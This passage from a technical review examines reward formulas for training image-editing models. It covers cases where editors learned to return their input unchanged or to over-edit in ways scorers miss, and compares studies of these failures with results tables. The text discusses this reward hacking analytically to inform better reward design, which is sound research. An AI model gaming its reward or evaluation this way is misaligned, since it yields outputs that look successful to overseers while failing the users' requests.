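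In the first stage of the method, the researchers freeze a vision-language model and train only a short set of extra input vectors, so that its captions work well with text-to-image rewards. Reference captions from a stronger model help keep its captions accurate. In the second stage, they freeze this captioner and train FLUX.1 Kontext with DiffusionNFT, using rewards from HPSv3, which reflects human preferences, and RealGen, which measures realism.

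Ma and colleagues tested the method on Lever-Bench, their set of 1,880 requests focused on cases where existing editors fail. They also trained the same editor with the raw instruction instead of the caption. EditScore supplied the execution and preservation scores.

| Version | Execution | Preservation | HPSv3 | GEdit-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.631 | 0.873 | 5.27 | 5.763 |
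| Trained with raw instructions | 0.731 | 0.904 | 5.98 | 5.755 |
| Lever-Edit | 0.704 | 0.926 | 14.98 | 5.788 |

The captions led to better preservation and slightly worse execution than raw instructions did. This is expected, because a caption also describes what to keep. The HPSv3 score almost tripled, but HPSv3 was one of the training rewards. The overall gain on GEdit-Bench was only 0.025 points.

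Ma and colleagues call their results competitive with training on edit rewards, but their results tables don't include an editor trained that way. Luo and colleagues did train FLUX.1 Kontext with EditScore, and its GEdit-Bench score rose from 6.15 to 6.87. The two setups differed, since the starting scores were not the same, but this gain of 0.72 points is so much larger than Ma and colleagues' gain that edit rewards probably work better.

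The main weakness is fine detail. A caption can't specify the passer-by's exact face, so the reward doesn't penalise the editor for changing it, and might even be higher for a more attractive stranger. The higher preservation score from EditScore suggests that the general content survived, but EditScore often misjudges preservation. Ma and colleagues do not measure how much detail is lost. A direct way to do so would be to compare faces in the source and the output with a face-recognition model, before and after training the editor.

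## Rewards that teach an editor to change too little

When a scorer marks execution and preservation separately, developers have to choose a formula to combine the two marks into one reward, and a bad choice can badly damage an editor. Zhao and colleagues trained the same editor with the same reward model under three formulas, and one of the resulting editors mostly returned its input.

### An editor that stopped editing

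The researchers started with Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 and trained it with DiffusionNFT for 150 steps, using 16 requests per step and 16 outputs per request. The reward model, FIRM-Edit-8B, scored each output from 1 to 5 for execution and for preservation, and the researchers rescaled both scores to a range of 0 to 1.

FIRM's marking rules score execution and preservation separately. The preservation prompt tells the judge to ignore whether the edit succeeded, so an unchanged copy of the source earns a 5. The execution prompt tells it to ignore unrequested changes and give a 1 if no requested change is visible. If the scores are rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, the copy has execution $E = 0$ and preservation $P = 1$.

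Zhao and colleagues first averaged the two scores, then tried giving execution more weight, and finally multiplied:

$$R = E\,(0.6 + 0.4P).$$

They call this product Consistency-Modulated Execution. The table gives results on GEdit-Bench, which uses VIEScore's 0 to 10 scale, and ImgEdit-Bench, which uses a 5-point scale.

| Reward | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit-Bench |
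|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| $0.5E + 0.5P$ | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| $0.6E + 0.4P$ | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| $E\,(0.6 + 0.4P)$ | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

With equal weights, the overall score collapsed, but perceptual quality rose because a photograph returned unchanged is still a good photograph. A developer who monitored only perceptual quality would have thought this was the best of the three runs.

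The averages also give a rough idea of how many edits failed. The overall score is the average of $\sqrt{SC \times PQ}$ over individual edits, where $SC$ is semantic consistency and $PQ$ is perceptual quality. This estimate assumes that some edits got 0 for semantic consistency, that all the others got the same mark, and that perceptual quality was constant. On those assumptions, about 86% of edits got 0 with equal weights, compared with about 11% before training, 24% with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and 9% with the product. Real marks vary more than this, but the collapse with equal weights was clearly severe, though not total.

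It is less clear what went wrong with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Zhao and colleagues write in the main text that these weights slightly reduced copying without preventing it, but in the appendix they write that execution partly improved and the editor then preserved too little of the source image. These are opposite failures, and semantic consistency can't distinguish them because it is the lower of the two marks. Some requests may have failed one way and some the other.

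In these experiments, the formula affected the GEdit-Bench score far more than the scorer did. Changing the formula moved the score by almost 7 points. Replacing FIRM-Edit-8B with the general models Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, apparently while keeping the product formula, lowered the score from 7.84 to 7.69 and 7.65, respectively.

Other details of training matter too. Zhao and colleagues also trained the editor with the reward from UniWorld-V2, which uses a general model's answer probabilities, and its score fell to 4.06. But UniWorld-V2's own version of Qwen-Image-Edit, trained with the same kind of reward on about 27,000 examples, scored 7.76. Zhao and colleagues seem to have done only one training run with each formula, so the exact differences are uncertain, but a fall from 7.54 to 1.06 is too large to be chance.

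### Four formulas on the same four edits

The scores for the street photograph show what each formula rewards. As before, the unchanged copy (A) scores 0 for execution and 1 for preservation. The faintly red car (B) scores 0.4 and 0.95, the correct edit (C) scores 0.95 and 0.95, and the red car with the altered face and re-lit street (D) scores 1 and 0.4.

| Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
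| Equal sum, $0.5E + 0.5P$ | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Minimum, $\min(E, P)$ | 0 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean, $\sqrt{EP}$ | 0 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| FIRM's product, $E\,(0.6 + 0.4P)$ | 0 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

All four formulas rank C first and the copy last, so any of them would work if the only aim were to rank these four pictures. However, the equal sum gives the copy half marks, while the other three give it zero.

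### Why training drifts towards copying

Training can reinforce only outputs that the editor produces, and on a hard request it may not produce C. Suppose the user asks for the passer-by to sit down, and a typical attempt scores 0.3 for execution and 0.5 for preservation. The equally weighted sum is 0.4 for this attempt and 0.5 for an unchanged copy.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies this small gap. If a group contains three such attempts and one copy, the usual group-relative formula gives the copy an advantage of +1.73 and each attempt −0.58. With FIRM's product, the attempts score 0.24 and the copy 0, so the copy's advantage becomes −1.73 and each attempt's +0.58.

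For a weighted sum with weights $w_E$ and $w_P$, an attempt scores higher than a copy only if

$$w_E\,E > w_P\,(1-P).$$

The left side is what the attempt gains through execution, and the right side is what it loses through damage. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the attempt in the example scores 0.38 and the copy 0.40, so copying still scores higher. An execution weight above 0.625 would put the attempt ahead. But if execution were only 0.1, the copy would score higher even with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For any fixed weights, some requests will be hard enough that copying scores higher than attempting the edit.

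Occasional successes may not prevent this. If the editor sometimes produces C and otherwise makes the attempt above, its average under the equal sum exceeds the copy's only if it produces C more than 18% of the time. A successful sample does get a larger advantage than a copy in the same group, but what made it succeed probably helps mainly with similar requests, while copying works for every request the editor usually gets wrong.

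Zhao and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that preservation was much easier to raise than execution. An editor already receives the source as an input and can raise preservation by following it more closely, but to raise execution it has to learn how a sitting person looks from this angle, in these clothes.

Neither account fully explains the size of the collapse. The untrained editor already did well on most GEdit-Bench requests, and on those an attempt should usually score higher than a copy of the source under the equal sum. The damage probably spread from hard requests to easy ones, because training changes one network that handles both. On easy requests, all 16 outputs may also get full marks for execution, so that training reinforces the ones with the highest preservation scores. That would push the editor towards smaller changes, at least until execution began to suffer.

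Language models show a similar pattern. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (roughly, word pieces). The length reward was easier to earn. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost all of it within about 100 training steps, while its correctness reward fell at first.

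They then tried lower weights for the length reward on a larger model, keeping correctness at 1. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. If editing is similar, it isn't surprising that moving from equal weights to 0.6 and 0.4 was not enough.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With the GDPO algorithm, this raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition math problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. An editing reward could similarly count preservation only when execution exceeds some threshold, so an unedited copy of the source image would get no reward. FIRM's product applies this rule gradually, because preservation adds more to the reward as execution improves.

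### What FIRM's product costs

FIRM's formula gives an editor no reward for copying the source image, but it also penalizes damage only lightly. A complete edit with no preservation scores $1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. An edit that does 60% of what the user asked and preserves everything else also scores 0.6. If the user asked for a red car, the first edit might make the car red but move it to a different town, while the second might keep the street but make the car only partly red.

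The formula gives the over-edit (D) 0.76 and the under-edit (B) only 0.39. The two tie under the minimum and nearly tie under the geometric mean. Someone selling the car might agree with FIRM's ranking, but few people would want that ranking for family photographs.

A small gain in execution also raises FIRM's reward more than an equal gain in preservation. The ratio is about 2.6 for an edit as good as C and 6.7 for the hard attempt with scores of 0.3 and 0.5. When execution is 0, preservation has no effect, so an editor that fails to change the car gets the same reward whether it leaves the street intact or repaints it.

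FIRM's marking rules reduce the penalty for damage further. An output with one significant unintended change can get a 4 for preservation, and an output with two or three such changes gets a 3. The rules also allow small differences in lighting, so D would probably get a 3 or a 4, depending on how the judge treats the re-lit street. After rescaling, its preservation score would be 0.5 or 0.75 and its reward 0.8 or 0.9, compared with 1 for an edit that gets full marks on both scores.

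However, the rules excuse small differences in reflections and shadows, as well as physical consequences of the edit, such as wet ground when the user asks for rain. C should therefore lose no points for its red reflection. A reward that penalised such changes would add to the editor's incentive to change less.

There is little sign that the small penalty for damage caused harm in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Semantic consistency rose slightly, whereas widespread over-editing should have lowered it. However, training was short, and the judge may have missed small changes such as an altered face. Most of the overall gain came from perceptual quality, which rose by 0.34 points even though the reward did not measure it.

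Zhao and colleagues did not test the minimum or the geometric mean. Their results are good evidence that a copy should earn little or nothing, but not that this product is the best way to do that. The geometric mean also gives a copy 0 and treats the two failures equally.

### Do weighted sums always fail?

Long and colleagues made the fullest comparison of formulas for combining scores. For overall quality in Luo's benchmark, a plain average of all the scores matched human judgments on 77.1% of pairs. VIEScore's minimum did about as well, and SpatialReward's own formula did 3.2 percentage points better.

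When the reward was the minimum of the two scores, the editor's severe faults were repaired early in training, but it then stopped improving. With SpatialReward's formula, it kept improving and reached a higher peak. Long and colleagues attribute this difference to sparse feedback, since raising the higher score doesn't raise the minimum.

SpatialReward's formula includes a weighted sum of execution and preservation, with the same weights as in Zhao and colleagues' second run. On the hard request, an attempt with a perceptual quality of 0.9 would score about 0.45, less than the 0.48 for a perfect copy. Yet OmniGen2, the editor that Long and colleagues trained, did not collapse, and its semantic consistency on GEdit-Bench rose from 6.88 to 7.64.

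A weighted sum therefore creates an incentive to copy, but it doesn't always lead to copying. The two teams used different editors, scorers, requests and training algorithms, so it is hard to tell why OmniGen2 didn't learn to copy. It may have rarely produced near-copies during training, which would have left the algorithm little to reinforce. Or its training requests may have been easier for it.

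A weighted sum of the two rewards also worked for editing the same picture several times in a row. In *MT-EditFlow*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the weight of execution at 1 and tried a range of weights for preservation. They measured preservation against the original photograph, only in areas that none of the instructions covered. Training raised FLUX.1 Kontext's overall score after the third edit by 6.85 points. They treat reward hacking as a risk, and studied whether to combine the two rewards before or after comparing the outputs in a group.

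Their results also show that an execution reward can be too strict. One version rewarded a sequence only if every edit in it succeeded, which matches what a user wants but did not give an effective learning signal. If each edit succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ sequences with $K$ edits each contains $G\,p^K$ complete successes on average. With 16 sequences, three edits and $p = 0.3$, that is about 0.4, so most groups would contain no complete success. Averaging the success of the individual edits gives partial credit. A high threshold for execution on single edits would have the same weakness as the strict reward.

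### Copying to protect a product

An editor can learn to copy the source image even if the reward ignores the background. Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *ProductConsistency*, trained editors for advertising, where a user might ask the editor to put a photographed bottle on a bathroom shelf. The bottle's shape, logo and label text must stay the same, while everything around it should change.

In one experiment, the reward was the similarity between crops of the product from the input and edited pictures, measured with embeddings from SigLIP-2, a network similar to CLIP. The crops leave out the background, so the editor could in principle have earned a high reward while building a completely new scene, but it learned to reproduce the input picture.

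The table compares this reward with two others. All three runs started from a version of Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 that the researchers had already fine-tuned on product edits. The first row shows the original editor. DINO similarity compares the cropped products, and GPT-5.1 gave the other scores, from 0 to 10.

| Reward | DINO similarity | Product consistency | Aesthetics | Text fidelity | Overall |
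|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.708 | 8.46 | 8.25 | 7.60 | 8.10 |
| Similarity of the crops | 0.880 | 9.09 | 5.39 | 9.21 | 7.90 |
| EditReward | 0.781 | 8.76 | 8.31 | 8.95 | 8.68 |
| Cyclic reward | 0.799 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.89 | 8.71 |

The copying editor scored best on every preservation measure, including the two from GPT-5.1. Similarity metrics have the same bias towards an unchanged picture. The problem showed only in the aesthetics mark, which also covers following the instruction.

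The overall mark fell by only 0.2 points, which hid most of the damage, because it is a plain average of the other three marks and two of those reward copying. GEdit-Bench's formula multiplies its component scores instead, so a similar failure in Zhao and colleagues' experiment reduced the overall score from 7.54 to 1.06. Averaging can therefore hide copying in an evaluation as well as encourage it in training.

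Khanna and colleagues' preferred reward compares descriptions instead of pictures. The source photographs are synthetic, so each one comes with the text from which an image generator made it. The reward works as follows:

1. The editor places the product in a new scene.
2. Qwen3-VL writes a caption for the product in the edited picture.
3. SigLIP-2 turns the caption and the original description into embeddings.
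4. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

The researchers call this reward cyclic because it goes from a description to a picture and back. They combine it with a second reward that penalises misspelt words on the product. The two have equal weight, and the training algorithm normalises each separately.

Oddly, an unchanged copy should also score very well on this reward, because the caption of an untouched bottle matches the bottle's description and its label has no spelling mistakes. Neither reward depends on whether the image shows a bathroom shelf. Yet the trained editor's aesthetics mark did not fall.

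A likely explanation is that the cyclic reward barely penalizes harmless differences. A bottle on a shelf and the same bottle in the source photograph should produce almost the same caption, so copying the source would barely raise the reward. Similarity between crops probably keeps rising as the bottle's angle, size and lighting approach those in the source, which rewards the editor for moving towards a copy. If this is right, a preservation reward is safer when every acceptable output can score close to the maximum.

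Like Lever-Edit's captions, the cyclic reward loses fine detail, such as that of a logo. Its overall lead over EditReward is only 0.03 points. The scores are averages of three evaluations, but apparently not of three training runs, so the two rewards may be equally good.

Tests that measure only preservation can't show whether an editor has learned to change too little. In their experiments on PreserveReward, Li and colleagues used preservation scores as a training reward and then reported only how well the trained editors preserved the source. The average scores on GEdit-Bench stayed at about 9 out of 10 or below. The editors probably weren't just copying the source, since that should have pushed the scores towards 10. But if they had made every edit slightly weaker, the results would have looked like an improvement.

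### Keeping the scores apart

Another way to combine rewards is to normalise each one separately first, as *GDPO* and Qwen-Image-2.0-RL do. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) applies this to the number of requested changes that are missing and the number of unintended changes. Both are negative rewards, so a perfect edit scores 0 on each.

Normalising execution and preservation separately removes the advantage copying had in the earlier example, but it gives attempting the edit no advantage either. With three identical attempts and one copy, the copy gets −1.73 for execution and +1.73 for preservation, while each attempt gets +0.58 for execution and −0.58 for preservation. With equal weights, the two scores sum to zero for every output, so the group provides no training signal. If the attempts differ from one another, the better ones can still score higher.

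Normalisation also did not stop the language models trained by Liu and colleagues from optimising the easier reward first. As a further safeguard, *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning* samples 16 outputs from the untrained editor for each request and drops requests on which that editor changes too much of the source. The paper says this is meant to keep the judge's list of differences short, but it probably also removes many of the requests on which an unedited copy of the source would score higher than a typical attempt.

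In *ThinkRL-Edit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object to weighted sums altogether. They argue that an unchanged image can score very high on preservation, while an accurate edit may lose marks because it had to change more. This matters especially for the edits they study, which require reasoning, because the correct result may look very different from the source.

Their alternative ranks a group of outputs on execution, preservation and perceptual quality, and keeps only a set of outputs that all three rankings place in the same order. It then averages each remaining output's scores and computes advantages from those averages. Averaging can change the size of an advantage, but it can't put a worse output ahead of a better one, because the remaining outputs have the same order on every score.

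For the four street photographs, considering only execution and preservation, B and C can stay if the algorithm accepts ties, because C beats B on execution and equals it on preservation. The copy has to go because it beats every other output on preservation but loses to all of them on execution. D also has to go because it conflicts with all the others. Training would then reinforce C and discourage B.

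This prevents a copy from earning a reward when the other outputs attempt the edit. But it doesn't penalize the copy, and it ignores D, so the algorithm learns nothing from the clearest examples of under-editing and over-editing. It may also discard much of a group when execution and preservation conflict strongly, which is when the choice of formula matters most.

Li, Jiang and colleagues compared their method with a weighted average on KRIS-Bench, a set of edits that require knowledge or reasoning. They also tested a different way to measure execution, in which a judge answered yes-or-no questions written for each request instead of giving a score from 1 to 5. The reward was the share of yes answers.

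| Training reward | Execution | Preservation | Perceptual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks from 1 to 5, weighted average | 64.28 | 77.13 | 96.58 |
| Yes-or-no questions, weighted average | 68.04 | 78.81 | 96.51 |
| Yes-or-no questions, consistent rankings | 71.16 | 77.52 | 97.12 |

The weighted average did not lead to copying here. Without training, the same editor scored 59.68 for execution when it planned each edit and revised it once, as the trained versions did. Training with either weighted average raised that score. Training with the yes-or-no questions raised both execution and preservation, perhaps because the questions give credit for partial success, so a real attempt at the edit earns a higher reward.

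Replacing the average with consistent rankings raised execution by another 3.1 points but lowered preservation by 1.3. Li, Jiang and colleagues interpret this as removing a bias towards preservation. That fits the figures, but an average that weighted execution slightly more might have produced the same trade-off, and they did not report testing one.

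## Rewards that let an editor change too much

Training can also make an editor change more than the instruction permits. If the scorer doesn't detect that the passer-by's face has changed, the change doesn't lower the editor's reward. If outputs with altered faces also tend to score higher because they have redder cars or a glossier finish, training will make altered faces more common.

Both conditions matter. Write $A$ for an output's advantage and $D$ for the amount of unwanted change in it. If a training step raises each output's probability in proportion to its advantage, the average amount of unwanted change moves by an amount proportional to

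$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, D),$$

the covariance, which is positive when high-scoring outputs tend to contain more unwanted change. Damage that is unrelated to the score stays about as common as before. But unwanted change probably does accompany strong execution, because an editor that redraws a picture more freely can make the requested change more easily.

The scores for the street photograph show how often a scorer has to detect the damage for the correct edit to get the higher average reward. The correct edit (C) scores 0.95 for both execution and preservation. The edit with the red car, altered face and re-lit street (D) scores 1 for execution and 0.4 for preservation, so an equally weighted sum gives it 0.70. If the scorer misses the damage and gives D 0.95 for preservation, D's reward rises to 0.975, which is higher than C's constant 0.95. D therefore gets more on average unless the scorer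 detects the damage at least 9% of the time. With FIRM's product, which penalises damage lightly, the minimum is 22%.

Both thresholds are low, so a scorer that misses damage at random may do little harm. The danger is damage it misses almost every time, and the general judges' weakness on preservation suggests that many scorers consistently miss some kinds of damage.

An editor can change too much by altering other parts of the picture, exaggerating the requested change, or beautifying the image without being asked. The evidence is strongest for the first.

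### Spill into the rest of the picture

For Edit-GRPO, Xu and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Kontext with several versions of the reward. The execution-only version combined CLIP directional similarity with a 0-to-5 score from Qwen3-VL-32B. This judge received the source image, but its instructions covered only whether the editor had changed the correct object, met the requirements and produced a good-looking result. They gave it no clear reason to deduct points for unrequested changes, such as a repainted street.

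The table shows preservation outside the edited area and scores on GEdit-Bench. The unchanged ratio is the share of pixels that stayed nearly the same.

| Reward | Unchanged ratio | PSNR | Semantic consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.6% | 22.4 | 6.58 | 6.04 |
| Execution only | 52.5% | 21.2 | 7.02 | 6.44 |
| Preservation only | 64.1% | 24.5 | 5.42 | 5.09 |
| Both, added together | 57.9% | 22.8 | 6.63 | 6.15 |
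| Both, applied by region | 60.3% | 22.9 | 6.81 | 6.34 |

Rewarding only execution improved the edits but damaged the areas around them, while rewarding only preservation protected those areas but made the edits worse. The editor, training data and tests were the same, so this is good evidence that the reward itself can cause either failure.

GEdit-Bench's semantic consistency score, the lower of the marks for execution and over-editing, still rose after training that rewarded only execution. Either GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, missed the extra damage, or execution was usually the lower mark, so the damage didn't show in the score. A developer who relied on GEdit-Bench alone would have considered this run a success.

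The reward from UniWorld-V2, which scores the picture as a whole, led to larger losses. It raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score on ImgEdit-Bench from 3.52 to 3.82, but PSNR outside the edited area fell from 22.9 to 18.8 decibels. The typical error there therefore rose from about 7% to about 11% of the brightness range. Qwen-Image-Edit gained only 0.07 points on GEdit-Bench, while its unchanged ratio fell by 5.7 percentage points.

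Slight shifts of the whole scene and imperfect masks may account for some of this damage. But they also affect the untrained editor's scores, so they would explain the drop only if training made them more common.

### Separate rewards for separate regions

A single reward for the whole picture gives the training algorithm no information about which part of the picture earned it. If an output has a perfect red car and a ruined street, a high reward reinforces both. Edit-GRPO addresses this by applying each reward only to the part of the picture it concerns:

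1. The editor makes eight outputs for a request.
2. The masking procedure from the paper's evaluation marks the edit region for each output.
3. The execution reward scores the edit. The preservation reward compares the source and the output outside the edit region, using pixel differences, SSIM and LPIPS.
4. The algorithm normalises the two rewards separately within the group, so each output has an execution advantage and a preservation advantage.
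5. The execution advantage adjusts the editor's predictions inside the edit region, and the preservation advantage adjusts those outside it.

The last step needs a probability for each region. The editor works on a grid of image patches, so Xu and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the patches in a region $M$:

$$\log \pi_M = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k \in M} \log \pi_k.$$

Averaging stops a large street from outweighing a small car merely because it has more patches.

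Suppose D has an execution advantage of +1 and a preservation advantage of −1. If the algorithm adds the two with equal weights, the advantages cancel and the algorithm learns nothing from D. If it applies them by region, it reinforces the red car and discourages the changes to the street. Both updates alter the same network, so they aren't completely separate.

In the table, the regional version did better than the sum on every measure. However, the unchanged ratio improved partly because the reward includes pixel differences, which are almost what the ratio measures. Adding LPIPS and SSIM to the execution reward raised the ratio only from 52.5% to 53.5%, still below the untrained editor's 57.6%. Adding pixel differences as well raised it to 60.3%. The average LPIPS distance had already fallen below the untrained editor's before pixel differences were added, so the method improved more than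 just the unchanged ratio.

The regional method also improved execution less than UniWorld-V2's reward did, raising FLUX.1 Kontext's score on ImgEdit-Bench to 3.65, compared with 3.82. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that making the edit still conflicts with preserving the rest of the image, and that poor masks can affect training. If the instruction is to recolor a blue car, a mask that excludes the car's reflection could teach the editor to leave the reflection blue. An instruction such as "make it evening" applies to the whole image, so there is no region outside the mask to protect.

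The method also can't protect anything inside the mask. If the user asks for the passer-by to sit down, the mask will probably cover all of him, including his face. The preservation reward then doesn't measure changes to his face, and the execution prompt doesn't mention it either.

### Training on preservation scores

A more direct remedy is to reward preservation using a scorer that misses fewer unwanted changes. In November 2026, Li and colleagues compared PreserveReward with five older reward models. They used each to train Qwen-Image-2.1 with GRPO, generating 16 outputs per request, and then GPT-6.1-Sol scored the trained editors.

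On GEdit-Bench and GEditBench v2, it scored over-editing from 0 to 10 using VIEScore, with higher scores meaning fewer unintended changes. On KRIS-Bench, it scored preservation from 1 to 5.

| Reward model used in training | GEdit-Bench | Subject removal only | GEditBench v2 | KRIS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 8.79 | 8.83 | 3.67 |
| EditScore-7B | 8.93 | 8.89 | 8.92 | 3.62 |
| EditScore-72B | 8.73 | 8.71 | 8.70 | 3.28 |
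| FIRM-Edit-8B | 8.75 | 8.75 | 8.61 | 3.41 |
| RationalRewards-8B-Edit | 8.47 | 8.04 | 8.29 | 3.33 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-9B | 8.57 | 7.45 | 8.21 | 3.85 |
| PreserveReward-9B | 8.95 | 8.97 | 8.94 | 3.86 |
| PreserveReward-27B | 8.99 | 8.96 | 9.02 | 4.07 |

Training with four of the five older reward models made preservation worse on GEdit-Bench. UnifiedReward did the most harm when the editor had to remove or add something. The editor's score fell by 1.34 points for removals on GEdit-Bench and from 9.61 to 8.53 for additions on GEditBench v2, but by only 0.2 for colour changes. The effect of a reward evidently depends on the request, since on KRIS-Bench training with UnifiedReward improved preservation almost as much as training with the smaller PreserveReward did.

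Accuracy on human-ranked pairs did not predict which of the older reward models would harm the editor trained with it. RationalRewards was the most accurate of the five on the preservation pairs in Luo's benchmark, but training with it produced the worst editor on GEdit-Bench. EditScore-7B was about six points less accurate and produced the best editor. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but training pushes an editor toward outputs that the reward model overrates, and a fixed set of pairs may contain few of those.

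PreserveReward-27B raised the GEdit-Bench score by 0.13 points, about a ninth of the distance to a perfect 10. Another training run might have produced a somewhat different gain, but chance is a less likely explanation because scores improved on all three benchmarks. The largest gain was on KRIS-Bench, where the score for changing the number of objects rose from 3.16 to 3.90.

Without execution scores, the table can't rule out that the trained editor is making smaller changes, although Li and colleagues show some examples where it carries out the instruction. VIEScore's wording also provides some protection, because it reserves a 10 for an edit that is both effective and minimal. Neither replaces an execution score, especially since Edit-GRPO's preservation-only run improved preservation by editing less.

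All the scores also come from one judge, GPT-6.1-Sol. On Luo's benchmark, it was slightly less accurate than PreserveReward-27B, the reward model whose effects it is used to measure. If both models miss the same kind of damage, training could increase that damage without lowering the score. Human comparisons of the trained editors, with separate votes on execution and preservation, would address both problems.

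### Exaggerating the requested change

An editor can change only what the user asked for and still change it too much. If a user asks for a "slightly warmer" picture, a scorer that checks only whether the picture became warmer will accept a garish orange one.

CLIP directional similarity may even favour the exaggeration. In principle it ignores the size of a change, but real outputs also contain incidental differences, and a stronger edit makes these relatively less important. Suppose the requested change has size $s$ and the incidental differences have size $n$ in an unrelated direction. The similarity is then

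$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}.$$

If the acceptable range is 5 to 15 units of warmth, as before, and the incidental differences amount to 10, a shift of 10 scores 0.71 and a shift of 40 scores 0.97, so the score keeps rising well past the acceptable range. Edit-GRPO uses a version of this measure that compares the change in the picture with the instruction's embedding, and adding "slightly" to the instruction probably changes that embedding very little.

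This argument is about incentives, and there is little experimental evidence for it. Xu and colleagues combined the measure with a judge's mark weighted four times as heavily, which may have limited the effect. Neither their paper nor the one on PreserveReward reports whether trained editors exceed the requested degree of change.

Scores in ImgEdit-Bench's "Adjust" category weakly hint that UniWorld-V2's reward lets an editor change too much. Qwen-Image-Edit's score in this category fell from 4.37 to 4.21 after training with the reward, although its overall score rose. But FLUX.1 Kontext's score in the category rose from 3.81 to 3.90, and the scores don't distinguish edits that changed too much from edits that changed too little.

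Researchers could directly test whether training encourages exaggeration by asking an editor to make the same photographs "slightly warmer", "warmer" and "much warmer", before and after training, and measuring the shift in colour. If it does, the shift for "slightly warmer" should move towards the shift that "much warmer" produced before training. The same test would detect under-editing, which should reduce all three shifts.

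Preservation rewards are unlikely to solve this problem if they cover only what is outside the edit. A better reward would check how much the edit changes, for example by having the judge estimate an acceptable range before it sees the output.

### Beautification that nobody requested

In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes a tool that also "improved" her face. A smoothed face may look natural and have no obvious artefacts, so a judge that scores perceptual quality from the output alone has no basis for lowering the score and may even raise it. Only a comparison with the source can show that the woman no longer looks like herself.

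Some developers deliberately reward attractive faces. For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu and colleagues trained a portrait reward on human ratings of facial attractiveness and realistic skin and hair. They used it to train the text-to-image model, where there is no real person to misrepresent, and trained the editing model with other rewards. However, the final student model learns from both models, and the report includes no test of whether its edits make faces more attractive as a result. One safeguard is that the raters who scored general picture quality counted unnatural smoothing as a fault.

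The Qwen team added a separate face-identity scorer for editing because their vision-language reward for visual consistency did not reliably detect subtle shifts in a person's identity. The scorer uses embeddings, and scorers of this kind typically rely on a network trained to recognise people, which gives more similar embeddings to photographs of the same person than to photographs of different people. The reward can therefore fall if an edit turns the passer-by into a similar-looking stranger.

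Xu and colleagues did not compare training with and without this scorer, so how much it helped is unclear. It also seems insufficient, since the model they trained with it on both tasks at once still altered some faces.

Recognition networks learn to ignore differences between photographs of the same person, such as lighting, make-up and expression, so they may also overlook smoother skin or a missing scar. In that case, the scorer would prevent an editor from replacing the passer-by but not from retouching him. Number plates, labels and pets would need their own scorers.

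### When a tool removes a visible difference

In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* reported that BBC Wales had asked five AI tools to "make this person normal" in photographs of people with visible differences, a term that covers scars, birthmarks and skin conditions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences and left other elements, including clothing and hair, unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused. Given a second photograph, Gemini also refused, while ChatGPT and Grok made the change again.

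These results are troubling, but they aren't examples of unrequested beautification. The instruction asked for a change to the person without specifying it, and three tools removed the visible difference. The edits might score well on the usual measures, because the tools changed the face as the prompt implied and kept the rest. An execution score wouldn't capture the objection to how the tools interpreted "normal".

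A separate case in the same article is closer to over-editing. Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare genetic skin condition, found that a photograph in a workplace newsletter showed her with smoother skin, without the redness and the hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange images. Canva said it does not automatically retouch photographs and was looking into the case, but the cause remains unknown.

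Such outputs do not show whether the reward, the training data or the prompt caused them. An editor trained mostly on retouched portraits could smooth skin before any reinforcement learning. In the article, Jaymie Thomas, co-founder of AI Wales, pointed to the training material, explaining that AI systems are more likely to reproduce patterns they have seen often. The prompt clearly contributed in the BBC Wales tests, and differences in safeguards may explain why some tools refused.

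To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would need to compare the same editor before and after reinforcement learning, using a neutral request such as "replace the background". The reward would be a likely cause if scars disappeared more often after training, but not if the rate stayed the same. Outsiders can't run this test on commercial tools unless the developers provide both versions.

### Small changes over several edits

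People often edit a picture in several steps, with each output becoming the source for the next edit, so damage too slight to notice in one step can build up. If the first edit slightly alters the passer-by's face, a scorer that compares the second output only with the first output will reward keeping the altered face.

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-R2*, avoid this by comparing every output with the original photograph. They trained BAGEL, an open model that works with both text and images, on sessions of three edits. After each edit, the reward is an equally weighted sum of three scores:

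- The execution score is 1 if the output follows the latest instruction and 0 otherwise.
- The preservation score is the DINO similarity to the original photograph, averaged over the background and the objects that no instruction has changed.
- The session score is 1 if the output also respects earlier instructions, such as a rule that every added object must be purple, and 0 otherwise.

Before each edit, the model rewrites the instruction to include anything relevant from earlier in the session. "Change its color" might become "change the color of the podium to purple". Training rewards the rewriting and the picture together. Training also ends a session once an edit scores below 0.5, because Ye and colleagues found that vision-language judges tend to score badly degraded pictures too highly.

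They tested the method on 720 sessions. The table shows preservation after each edit and execution on the third edit, counting only sessions where the earlier edits succeeded.

| Version | Preservation, edit 1 | Preservation, edit 2 | Preservation, edit 3 | Execution, edit 3 |
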